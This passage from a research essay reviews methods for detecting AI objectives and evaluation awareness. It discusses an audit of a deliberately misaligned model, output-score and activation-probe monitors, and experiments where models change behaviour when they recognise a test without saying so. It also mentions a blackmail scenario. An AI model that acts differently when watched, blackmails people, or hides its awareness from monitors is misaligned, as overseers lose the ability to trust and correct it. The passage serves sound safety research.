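The best test described so far of whether a model's objective can be stated in words is the audit of the misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5, in which auditors sometimes discovered the planted motive with the help of a natural language autoencoder. But Anthropic had planted that motive partly through documents that described it, so the model had learned the description along with the behaviour. A model that acquired an objective from rewards alone might not have learned a description of it.

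Researchers may also be able to detect, without reading activations, things that a model could say but usually doesn't. Aranguri's *Logits as a New Monitor for Evaluation Awareness* does this for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. This matters for goals because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed so much evaluation awareness that it never blackmailed anyone in the scenario above, and Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an earlier version.

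Aranguri's monitor uses the model's output scores to estimate how likely it is to write a sentence that expresses such awareness. For any particular sentence, the probability is

P(sentence) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × …

Suppose a model mentions being tested in one reply out of 1,000. We would need to sample about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing this once, but we can detect a small probability from the model's output scores without waiting for such a reply. This method does not depend on whether the model represents the idea as a direction, a curve or anything else.

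An output-score monitor assumes that a model that recognises a test has some tendency to say so. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints (code annotations) more often when a task looked like an evaluation, then resampled the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The gap in type-hint use was still 7.0% in their main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. Someone reading the reasoning would have missed this. An output-score monitor might have caught it, because resampling discards sentences that mention a test without making the model less likely to write them. A model trained never to mention tests would be harder for the monitor to catch.

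Activation probes for evaluation awareness have a mixed record. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe built from simple contrasting pairs works on benchmarks it has not seen, but this may partly reflect format, since benchmarks tend to look alike. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that standard probes labelled more than 94% of ordinary requests as evaluations when the requests were put into a benchmark format. Probes trained on data that separated format from context did learn the distinction. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which uses a model built to have this awareness without voicing it, the best of ten probes had a median AUROC of only 0.661 across four benchmarks. Aranguri presents the output-score monitor as a complement to activation methods, which seems right because the two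 are likely to fail in different cases.

### Which goals the evidence covers

Researchers have convincingly read a model's current target from its activations, but mainly in a small network playing a game where they could define the target square by square. They can also read traits and emotions, which are standing tendencies that make some behaviour more likely, but this is not enough to tell what a model is trying to achieve. The evidence on objectives that can be stated comes from a single objective that researchers planted. None of these studies tests whether a goal lies on a curve or shows that a goal is active all the time.

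If a tendency exists only in how a network responds across many situations, its weights may be a better place to look for it than any single activation. Parameter decomposition could be a way to examine the weights, but its results so far concern behaviors like closing brackets and attending to recent tokens.
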